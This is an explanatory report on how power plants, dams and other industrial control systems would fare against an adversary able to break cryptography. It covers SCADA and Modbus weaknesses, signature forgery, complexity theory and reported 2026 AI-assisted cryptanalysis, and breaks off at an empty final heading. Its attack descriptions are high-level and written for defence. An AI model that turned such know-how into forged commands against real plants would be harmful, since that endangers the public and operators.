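# Critical infrastructure under an adversary that can break cryptography: power plants, dams, satellites and particle accelerators

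## Control systems, cryptography and the adversary in question

Computers open the gates of dams, balance electricity grids, regulate the turbines of power stations, point satellites and steer the beams of particle accelerators. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. An OT failure can break machinery and hurt people, whereas the failure of an office system mostly results in lost data or time.

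Some of this equipment relies on cryptography to tell genuine commands from forged ones. The consequences of that reliance became a practical question in December 2026, when the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. What an attacker who can break cryptography could do to a dam or any other plant depends first on how the plant receives commands.

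### One command, from the screen to the valve

Suppose an operator at a water utility wants to open a valve from 40 percent to 60 percent at a reservoir thirty kilometres away. The operator enters the instruction on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that also displays the state of the process, and the HMI passes it to a control server. The sever and screens together make up the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which lets a few people monitor and control many distant sites. The server sends a message to the reservoir by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. A controller at the reservoir receives the message and drives the motor that turns the valve. The controller is a small, rugged industrial computer, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC).

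The controller then regulates the flow on its own. It compares a sensor's measurement of the flow with the target it has received (the set point) and adjusts the valve until the two agree. Much field equipment has enough local programming to keep working when the link to the control centre fails. The server polls each controller for readings at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. The operator sees only the numbers that the controller has reported, not the valve itself. An attacker can therefore do harm by sending a false command that moves the valve, or a false reading that can lead an honest operator to move it wrongly.

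A power station has the same chain within one site, and engineers there call it a distributed control system. It exchanges data with the grid's supervisory system so that generation matches demand.

Commands and readings travel in an industrial protocol, an agreed message format. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes Modbus, one of the most widespread, as a way for one machine to read and write memory addresses on another. The operator's command amounts to "write 60 into the cell that holds the valve's position". Basic Modbus neither encrypts messages nor verifies who sent them, so a controller that uses it carries out commands from anyone who can reach it. DNP3, common in North American electricity and water utilities, has security extensions, but older installations often lack them. OPC UA, a newer format that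 links equipment from different makers, has encryption and authentication built in. Secure versions of the older protocols have existed for more than two decades, yet many operators still run the insecure ones, according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) statement quoted by MeriTalk.

Such equipment has stayed tolerably safe mostly because it is hard to reach. Plants arrange their networks in layers, usually described by the Purdue model. Level 0 is the physical process with its sensors and motors. Level 1 contains the controllers, and level 2 contains the operators' screens and supervisory software. Level 3 serves the whole site, with databases of past readings, scheduling software, and the workstations from which engineers reprogram controllers. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's ordinary business network. The valve command travelled down from level 2, but an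 intruder who enters through an office computer starts at the top and has several layers to cross.

Segmentation makes those crossings hard by dividing a network so that traffic passes between parts only at guarded points. The most common guard is a firewall, a device that blocks any traffic its rules do not permit, and NIST advises rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate. A data diode is stricter because its hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so managers at level 3 can receive readings from level 2 but nothing can come back down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also lists an isolation plan among its principles for connecting OT.

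Rodda and Mavroudis describe segmentation as a "walled garden" with a single point of failure, because anyone who gets over the wall finds defenceless devices. Engineers and equipment vendors need to work on distant sites, and they commonly connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel across the public internet or another shared network. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) mentions such tunnels connecting sites whose own control equipment may use no encryption at all. In that case, the tunnel provides nearly all of the network's cryptographic protection. That protection would fail if the tunnel's encryption were broken, whereas a data diode would keep working because it does not depend on encryption.

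### Why proof of origin matters more than secrecy

Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read it. Authentication proves that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has changed it on the way. A digital signature is a form of authentication that anyone can check but only one party can produce. A utility can sign its messages and leave them readable, but people who run plants often confuse encryption with authentication. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food for guidance it published in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that many of these operators took "secure communication" to mean encrypting everything, and feared they would then be unable to monitor their own traffic or trace faults in it.

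Signing matters more than encryption for the valve command, because someone who can forge the command can control the flow of water, while an eavesdropper learns only that the valve is 60 percent open. NIST accordingly ranks the goals of OT security differently from those of an office. Integrity (nobody has tampered with data or equipment) and availability (the system keeps running) usually come before confidentiality, with safety above all three. CISA's advice from the interviews follows the same order, recommending that operators sign OT messages broadly and encrypt those that carry sensitive information, such as passwords and key exchanges.

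That last exception matters because an attacker who decrypts traffic and finds an engineer's password in it can use the password to control the equipment.

Controllers and the computers around them run built-in software, called firmware, which manufacturers update. Many newer devices check an update's signature before they accept it. Forged firmware changes what the device does from then on, including what it reports, whereas a forged valve command does its damage once and the operator can reverse it. CISA warns that malicious software that gets past signature checks can persist undetected.

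Authentication can also reduce availability, which is one reason operators hesitate to adopt it. Under the IEC 61850 standard, some protective messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators told CISA they feared that slower devices could not sign and check messages in that time. If authentication delays the message to trip a breaker, it may cause the kind of damage an attacker wants. The objection is reasonable, and it partly explains why so much equipment still accepts messages without verifying their source.

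### Shared keys, public keys and certificates

In symmetric cryptography both ends hold the same secret key. The best-known method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. With a shared key, the control server can encrypt a message or attach a short code that only a holder of the key could have computed. These methods are fast enough to run on modest hardware. Managing the keys is difficult, because a utility with hundreds of remote sites must place a secret key at each one, store every copy safely and replace any that leaks. Because both ends hold the same key, either can also forge messages in the other's name. A shared key therefore works well between two devices that trust each other, but poorly for a manufacturer with a million customers.

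Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. Each party has two related keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The security of these methods depends on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the main methods, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is supposed to take impractically long. Anyone who finds a fast way to recover them can calculate the private key from the public one. Public-key methods are slow, so most systems use them only at the start of a conversation, to prove identity and agree on a shared key, and then switch to a symmetric method. As CISA points out,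 the security of the exchange can therefore depend on public-key cryptography even where a stronger symmetric cipher protects most of the data.

A public key is of little use to a controller that cannot tell whose key it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by an authority the device already trusts, which states that a given key belongs to a given server, engineer or manufacturer. The device needs to hold only the authority's public key to check certificates from any number of parties it has not dealt with before. This concentrates risk in the authority, because anyone who could sign as the authority could issue a certificate in any name. Most of the operators CISA interviewed found certificates difficult to deploy and maintain, and some feared that an expired one would cause a device to discard a critical safety message. A few considered leaving expiry dates unenforced at first.

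### The adversary

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. For the valve, it includes the operator's screen, the server, the radio link, the controller, the engineers' workstations, the vendor's remote connection, any memory stick brought into the plant, and the staff. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, says the attack surface grows as companies connect their plants to their office networks.

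Cryptography protects some of those points and has no bearing on others. This report considers a computationally strong adversary, who can solve mathematical problems that cryptography assumes nobody can solve in practice. Such an attacker needs no stolen password, accomplice or software bug. Most writing on the danger to infrastructure assumes a large quantum computer, but an AI that found a faster way to solve these problems on ordinary computers would fit the definition equally well. A controller that accepts a forged signature will do so however the attacker obtained the key, so CISA's account of what a quantum attacker could do to OT also applies to any cryptographic method that an AI breaks. The attacker could pose as a trusted source, alter messages undetected, and decrypt the information that protects a channel. CISA's assurances about which methods would survive apply less readily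 to an AI, because they concern what quantum computers can do.

Most intruders so far have got in without breaking cryptography. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to the Chinese state, steals account credentials from office networks, and can use any that also work in the plant to get in there. Other attackers have tampered with a trusted vendor's software updates or used poorly restricted remote connections. Sound cryptography doesn't stop any of these methods. For example, an intruder who logs in with an engineer's password gets a valid encrypted session, and every signature verifies.

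A software flaw can be patched in the affected product and a stolen password can be changed, but a broken cryptographic method exposes every product that uses it and has to be replaced in all of them. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a physical token, helps against someone who has only a password. It is less help against this adversary, because CISA cautions that existing schemes may themselves rely on public-key cryptography. Safeguards that don't depend on cryptography hold up better. For example, NIST advises plants to leave the physical key on each controller turned to "Run" unless an engineer is reprogramming it. Where the hardware enforces that setting, the controller won't accept a new program, even a perfectly forged one.

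A single AI could act as more than one of these adversaries. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could already find and exploit software flaws by itself, had also helped researchers discover improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms, though none that affected a system in use. The following month more than a hundred companies signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure. Axios reported that their concern was that AI makes advanced hacking cheap and widely available, which would be true even if no one ever broke a cipher. In a real intrusion, the same system might write a deceptive email, exploit a bug and compute a key within one afternoon. Distinguishing the adversaries is still useful, because otherwise every harm an AI could do to a power station looks like a consequence of broken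 cryptography.

Breaking cryptography gives an attacker nothing new on a link that carries plain Modbus, since the controller obeys any message that reaches it. If an encrypted tunnel is the only barrier between the internet and that link, however, breaking the encryption may be all the attacker needs to reach the controller. CISA leans towards expecting a modest effect overall. It holds that OT often depends less on cryptography than IT does, that it may be exposed "in rare critical instances", and that a sophisticated attacker could already bring about similar consequences by other means. But a plant can also be unaffected by a cryptographic break because it was never protected.

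An adversary that can break cryptography also weakens the claim that a system is secure. Engineers set out such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that states its evidence and assumptions. The argument often assumes, sometimes without stating it, that nobody can forge a signature. Without that assumption, only some of the conclusions still hold. The water utility may no longer be able to claim that outsiders cannot open its valve. But if the pipe is narrow enough, it may still be able to claim that no command, genuine or forged, can release more water than the channel below can carry.

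## Theory: what greater computing power can break and what it cannot

How much of the water utility's protection fails depends on which problems the attacker can solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering two primes from their product. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two devices agree on a shared key over an open line, relies on the discrete logarithm problem. This is the problem of finding which power of a known number leaves a given remainder when divided by a known prime. Elliptic-curve methods use a variant of the same problem. Post-quantum methods, designed to resist quantum computers, mostly use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Symmetric ciphers such as AES are not built on a single mathematical problem of this kind, and neither are hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short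 fingerprint. Their designers make them scramble the data thoroughly and rely on nobody finding a way to reverse it.

A solution to one of these problems may not help solve the others, so the table below sorts computationally strong adversaries into grades. Each adversary can also do whatever those listed above it can.

| Grade of adversary | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: tries keys at enormous speed but has no better method | Short keys and guessable passwords | Every sound method with keys of full modern length |
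| Factoring: solves factoring and discrete logarithms | RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves, with the certificates and firmware signatures that use them | Post-quantum methods, AES, hash functions |
| Public-key: breaks every method by which strangers agree on a secret in public | Post-quantum key exchange as well | AES with keys installed in advance, signatures built from hash functions |
| Inverting: runs ciphers and hash functions backwards | Every cipher and signature that relies on a hard problem | One-time pad, one-time authentication, physical separation |

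### Why speed alone is not enough

Suppose an attacker has intercepted a message encrypted with a 128-bit AES key and tries every key in turn. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one. The universe is roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A million such machines would need about ten million years to try every key, and each bit added to the key's length doubles the work.

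Greater speed does break short keys and passwords. The same machine would try every 56-bit key, the length used in the old DES standard, in less than a tenth of a second. It would try every eight-character password in under a hundredth of a second if it could test guesses against a stolen file rather than a login screen that locks after a few failures. The ordinary safeguards are full-length keys, long random passwords, and retiring equipment that cannot use either.

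Better algorithms are a greater danger than more computing power. Methods of factoring that are much faster than trying every possible prime have existed for decades, so RSA keys need 2,048 bits or more, while AES keys need only 128. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) observed that twenty years of research had vastly improved these methods, and that the earliest guess at a safe key size had recently proved too small. He found no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard, and people were confident that it was only because everyone who had tried to find an easy method had failed.

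### What quantum computers would change

Two quantum algorithms show how differently a better method can affect different kinds of cryptography. Peter Shor's, from 1994, defeats RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves. It works by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, choose another number, say 7, and write down the remainders that successive powers of 7 leave on division by 15: 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps. Go half that distance, to the second remainder, which is 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one picks another.)

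For a 600-digit number, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats by any known method. A large quantum computer could find the repeat in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length of an RSA key would multiply the attacker's work by only about eight. Nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't also find it quickly, so an AI might conceivably discover a way to do so.

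Lov Grover's algorithm, from 1996, is much less damaging. It searches N possibilities in about √N steps, which reduces the search for a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. At a billion steps a second, that would still take around five hundred years. Because the steps must run one after another, splitting the search among a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster. Using a 256-bit key raises the number of steps back to about 2¹²⁸.

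Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can find a cipher's key faster than Grover's if it only tests keys, without using the cipher's internal structure. The proof doesn't cover an attacker, human or AI, who finds a weakness in how AES scrambles data.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows which of the stronger adversaries can exist, because the answer depends on unsolved questions about how hard certain problems are to solve. Impagliazzo's 1995 paper sorted the possible answers into five "worlds", any of which might be ours, using two classes of problem called P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the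 example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check.

Forging a signature is a problem of this second kind. A controller has to check a firmware signature quickly before it installs an update, so an attacker can use the same check to recognise a successful forgery. If P equals NP, finding a forgery is also quick. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) gives the general argument that any function that is easy to compute would then be easy to run backwards, since a computer can test a guess at the input by computing the function.

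Impagliazzo explains the worlds through Professor Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards. A utility similarly needs a problem that its own controller can solve and an intruder can't.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something with much the same effect holds, so any problem whose solution can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as much effort as solving it. This doesn't protect a utility, because an attacker will put more effort into one break than the utility can put into each message. In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to find, but whoever finds them can't solve them either. *Quantum Pessiland*, a 2026 paper, describes it as "a miserable world" with essentially no classical cryptography.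 An adversary of the inverting grade could exist in any of these three worlds.

Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The teacher, Grouse, can pick an answer first and compute a problem from it that his pupil Gauss cannot solve. Strangers still cannot agree on a secret over an open line, so this world corresponds to an adversary that can break public-key cryptography. In Cryptomania, strangers can agree on a secret this way. Grouse and a favourite pupil can settle on a problem in front of the whole class, and only Gauss fails to solve it. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to reality, as far as anyone knew, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 there was no replacement if factoring and discrete logarithms both became easy. Post-quantum methods now provide one, as long as they remain secure.

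Control systems could still be protected fairly well in Minicrypt, because digital signatures still work there. A manufacturer can build a signature scheme from a hash function alone. To sign a single yes or no, it picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". To say yes, it reveals the first secret. Anyone can hash that secret and compare the result with the published hash, but nobody else can produce the second secret without inverting the hash function. Practical versions can sign whole firmware files, but their signatures are larger. They don't help a device that checks only RSA signatures. Engineers could also protect commands by installing a shared AES key in each controller by hand.

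A proof that P does not equal NP wouldn't show that the utility's cryptography is secure. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that secure cryptography based on hard problems needs P and NP to differ, but that this alone isn't enough. The difference would guarantee only that some instances of some problems are hard, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* lists whether the first kind of hardness can yield the second as a long-standing open question. Factoring, for example, might be easy even if P and NP differ.

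### Why a proof that P equals NP might break nothing

The opposite proof would be less catastrophic at first than it sounds. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

One reason is that the definition of "quickly" includes running times too long to be practical. Impagliazzo deliberately ignored whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be feasible. For a 128-bit AES key, n is 128 and n¹⁰⁰ is 2⁷⁰⁰, far more steps than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would take.

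A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without producing one. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin found a partial remedy, which is to run every possible program side by side, give the shorter ones more time, and check each output. If a fast program for finding keys exists, this procedure will eventually reach it. But the delay doubles with every bit of the program's length, so if the program were 1,000 bits long, the procedure would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as running the program directly.

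There is now a real example of a theoretical collapse with no practical effect. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed by Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, concerned an NP problem called 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the problem as a row of n switches with a list of rules, each about at most three switches. The task is to find or count the settings that obey every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n.

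In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with 3-SAT algorithms whose running times have exponents that grow slightly more slowly than n. Cook (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this left open whether P equals NP. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that a weaker hypothesis holds, under which solving 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time.

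The new algorithms outperform existing ones only on problems too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's sharper method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, considers counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables. For this problem, improvements to Anthropic's method cut the size at which it overtakes the best existing ones from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, but the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

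Even ignoring the hidden constants, these methods would be poor tools against AES. An attacker can translate the search for a 128-bit key into switches and rules, but the translation takes thousands of switches because it must also represent the cipher's intermediate results. With 10,000 switches and a hidden constant of 1, OpenAI's better bound is about 2³³⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key.

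Theory can also mislead by making a practical attack look unimportant. A method that recovered an AES key in 2⁷⁰ steps would not settle whether P equals NP, but the machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second could finish in about twenty minutes. For any new result, a plant operator needs to know how many steps the attack takes at the key length in use.

### A cipher that no computer can break

The one-time pad is secure against every grade of adversary. For example, the valve command "60" is 00111100 in eight bits. The sender and receiver share a key of eight random bits, say 10110001. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 10001101, and the receiver flips the same bits back.

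An attacker who tries all 256 keys on a one-byte message encrypted with a one-time pad gets all 256 possible messages and can't tell which is right. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the intercepted text reveals nothing about the message beyond its length, whatever computing power the attacker has. Engineers call this information-theoretic security. It holds only if the key is truly random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. A key that a computer has expanded from a shorter one doesn't qualify, because the security then depends on how hard the expansion method is to break.

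A one-time pad is not enough on its own to protect commands to a valve, because it keeps them perfectly secret but does not prove where they came from. An intruder who guesses that the encrypted message is "60" can flip three of its bits in transit, and the controller will decode it as "100".

### Authentication that no computer can forge

Wegman and Carter showed how to authenticate messages with a shared key in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). The sender attaches a short tag computed from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects any message whose tag doesn't match.

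In one common version, the sender splits the message into L blocks of n bits and treats each block as a number, m₁ to m_L. The two ends share two secret random numbers of n bits, a and r. The tag is

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_L aᴸ + r,

calculated in a finite field, a system of 2ⁿ numbers in which every sum and product is again one of the 2ⁿ. Messages have a fixed length or include their length in a block.

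Because r is random and used only once, the tag reveals nothing about a. Suppose an attacker intercepts a genuine message and substitutes a different one, with a tag of the attacker's choosing. The controller accepts it only if the difference between the two messages, put through the same formula without r, equals the difference between the two tags. This condition is an equation in a with no power higher than L, so it has at most L solutions. Since all 2ⁿ values of a remain equally likely to the attacker, the substitution succeeds with probability at most L/2ⁿ, however much computing power the attacker has.

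With 128-bit tags, a 256-byte command has 16 blocks, and a forgery succeeds with probability at most 16/2¹²⁸, or about 5 × 10⁻³⁸. For a 16-megabyte firmware file, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

Wegman and Carter proposed to keep the same a for many messages and replace only r. *Key recycling in authentication* (Portmann, 2012) found a gap in their argument. An attacker who can see the receiver reject a forgery can rule out a few values of a, and after enough attempts would know a completely. But the leak is tiny. Someone who sent a forged 16-block command every second for thirty years would have less than one chance in 10²⁸ of ever succeeding.

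AES-GCM, a standard way of using AES on the internet, already computes tags of nearly this form. It derives both a and r from a short AES key instead of taking them from a store of random bits. This is far more convenient, but it makes the tag's security depend on AES.

### How much key a valve would need

Suppose the control server sends the reservoir one command every second and uses 128 fresh bits, or 16 bytes, for each r. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so a year of commands uses about 505 MB. An ordinary 32 GB memory card would hold enough bits for about 63 years.

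The readings that come back need tags as well. If the server polls the controller every five seconds, they add about 101 MB of key a year. *Direct Proof of Security of Wegman-Carter Authentication with Partially Known Key* (2013) analyses a more cautious scheme that uses a completely new key for every message. In the version above, that means replacing a as well as r, which doubles the totals. Secrecy takes more key because the pad must be as long as the traffic. At 256 bytes a second, that comes to about 8 GB a year, which is still manageable.

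### Why hardly anyone does it

Somebody has to take the card to the reservoir, because sending its contents over the network would make them only as secure as the encryption protecting the transfer. A utility with 300 sites needs 300 different cards, each with a matching copy at the control centre. Quantum key distribution, which sends fresh key as pulses of light, could replace some of these deliveries, but it needs its own authentication. *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography* warns that an attacker who breaks one round can obtain the authentication key for the next, and continue this way through all future rounds.

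The card is small but hard to protect. Half a gigabyte of key material in an unstaffed roadside cabinet is easier to copy than a 128-bit key, which can stay inside a tamper-resistant chip that uses it without releasing it. A thief who copies the card can forge commands until the utility notices and replaces it. The copies at the control centre are even more valuable to a thief.

Both ends must also agree on which 16 bytes of key come next. Numbering the messages solves most of this problem, because a receiver can skip ahead after missing a message and reject any number it has already seen. Backups are more dangerous. A server that crashes and restarts from last night's backup may reuse old key bits on new commands. An attacker can then subtract one tag from the other to cancel the shared r, leaving an equation with only a handful of possible values for a. To prevent this, the server must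 keep its count of used key in memory that restoring a backup does not reset, and skip well ahead after every restart. A utility would have to do this correctly at every site for decades.

One-time authentication can't replace firmware signatures because it uses shared keys, so a manufacturer would need a separate store of secret keys for every device it has sold. It also doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the control server.

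For most links, AES with a key that an engineer installs by hand gives almost the same protection as stored key, with much less trouble. AES used this way fails only against the inverting adversary, which may never exist. Stored key is easier to justify where commands are few and a forged one would be disastrous. A site that used it for only ten critical commands a day would need 58 kilobytes of key a year.

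### Physical separation

Impagliazzo concluded that people in Algorithmica would have to identify one another by physical measurements that nobody could forge, sent over channels that nobody could tamper with. Any file reachable over an insecure connection would effectively be public. Learning programs could imitate a particular person's behaviour, so a familiar voice on the telephone would no longer confirm an unusual order. Impagliazzo slightly overstates the case in claiming that any code could be broken, since the one-time pad would still work. But the pad's security is also partly physical, because it depends on the cabinet that holds the card storing the key.

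Data diodes and hardware key switches hold against every grade in the table. They fail in other ways, such as when a technician connects a laptop on the wrong side of the diode or leaves a controller's switch in the programming position. Separation also removes the convenience that led the utility to connect its sites. A valve thirty kilometres away can't be both remotely controlled and fully cut off from outside networks, so the utility has to decide which operations are dangerous enough to justify sending someone to do them by hand.

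## Cryptanalysis: the weaknesses AI has found so far

In 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography, but none of the published ones would let an outsider forge a command protected by a key of modern length. They concern short RSA keys, a signature scheme that never came into use, and the lattices behind the main post-quantum standards. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced further weaknesses that may be more serious, but did not name the cryptography they affect.

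### Short RSA keys

Older devices may still use 1,024-bit RSA keys, half the usual minimum length today. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two cheaper ways to attack such keys, which its AI agents developed with human cryptographers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

One of the attacks forges a signature without revealing the private key. The attacker needs access to a service that signs whatever numbers it receives, and has to collect about four billion signatures before choosing what to forge. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, describes a test in which two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. They produced one forged signature in under four days, using 391 years'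 work by a single processor core. Another group's experiment on the same key, reported in September, took 1,380 core-years and five months. Most of the reduction came from faster code and better organisation, and little from new mathematics. The agents also had an easier target, since they attacked a software imitation of a signing device, while the earlier group attacked real hardware.

Manufacturers have good defences against this attack. A server that signs once a second would need about 127 years to answer four billion requests, and one that signs a thousand times a second would need 46 days. Limiting and logging requests should therefore expose the attempt. The attack also fails if the signing device computes each message's hash itself, because the attacker can no longer choose the numbers it signs.

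DeepMind's other paper concerns factoring, which lets an attacker recover the private key itself from the public key alone. The method does some of the work once and reuses it for many keys. This preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each 1,024-bit key after that would take about a thirtieth of the usual amount. Nobody has implemented the method, and Antipov stresses that the saving comes from a mathematical model. If the model is right, an attacker could break 300 keys with roughly the computation normally needed for 11.

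Factoring one such key would currently cost about $30 million in rented computing, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a study of the encryption that protects web traffic. Combining the two estimates gives a rough figure of $1.1 million per key for a batch of 300. A government could afford either price, but few criminals could.

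Nobody has yet publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, but AI has helped people get closer. On 3 September 2026 the company Cognition used its coding system Devin to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in about three weeks and for about $400,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher then factored the 896-bit challenge number with Claude's help on idle graphics processors. Both used the standard factoring method, the number field sieve, unchanged. The AI wrote and tuned the software, which cut the work by a factor of four to eight. The same study of web encryption estimates that RSA-2048 is still about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers, so savings of this size make almost no difference to it.

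These results therefore fit the fast adversary, who breaks short keys with known methods. A factoring adversary would need a method that works on the keys now in use.

*Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of AI agents, produced a factoring algorithm on 25 November with a proven running time in the class L[1/3]. The best proven result since 1992 had been L[1/2]. The fraction describes how fast the work grows with the length of the number being factored, on a scale where 1 is exponential and 0 is polynomial. The number field sieve already appears to run in L[1/3], but that estimate rests on unproven assumptions. Cogentic's result proves that factoring can be done within this bound, but it does not give attackers a faster tool.

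### A weakness that experts had missed

HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. In July 2026, after experts had examined it for two years, Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours of working largely alone. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the symmetry roughly halves the effective strength of a key. For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

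This was a better method of attack, which is more worrying than a faster program. However, it defeated only one scheme and not the other lattice methods, so it does not match any of the grades of adversary. No plant was using HAWK, but if NIST had approved it and manufacturers had built it into controllers, the same discovery a few years later would have been expensive.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice. The attack concerns the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*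 (Tangermann, 2026) describes the group as a panel of 21 experts.

Both standards use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates a block of the lattice by a repeating pattern. The pattern keeps keys small and calculations quick. Anthropic's attack uses a quantum computer to exploit this pattern, which cryptographers had assumed did not help an attacker much. The best practical attacks do not use it. If n numbers generate each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, Anthropic's attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

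In both standards n is 256. The attack needs far more than the 2⁶⁴ steps that the bare expression n^(log₂ n) gives, because the real exponent also includes constants and a factor that rises with the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are hopelessly impractical.

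The attack's advantage grows as n increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more blocks for greater security, so their stronger versions do not reach the values of n where the attack works best. Anthropic found no improved attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The attack also does not affect signatures built from hash functions.

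Experts differ somewhat about the future of the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which derive from OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers, but are only slightly faster than exponential. NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* of 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

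CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because keeping RSA and elliptic curves would be no safer. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough for Anthropic's attack could break those older methods with far less effort, and this applies to control systems too. For systems that already use the new standards, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises doing nothing yet, because a hurried change could introduce a worse mistake. The lattice attack is only a theoretical step towards the public-key adversary, who could break the replacements as well as the originals. For equipment that will run for thirty years, it is sensible to choose the highest security level it can support and make sure engineers can change the method later.

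### The undisclosed weaknesses

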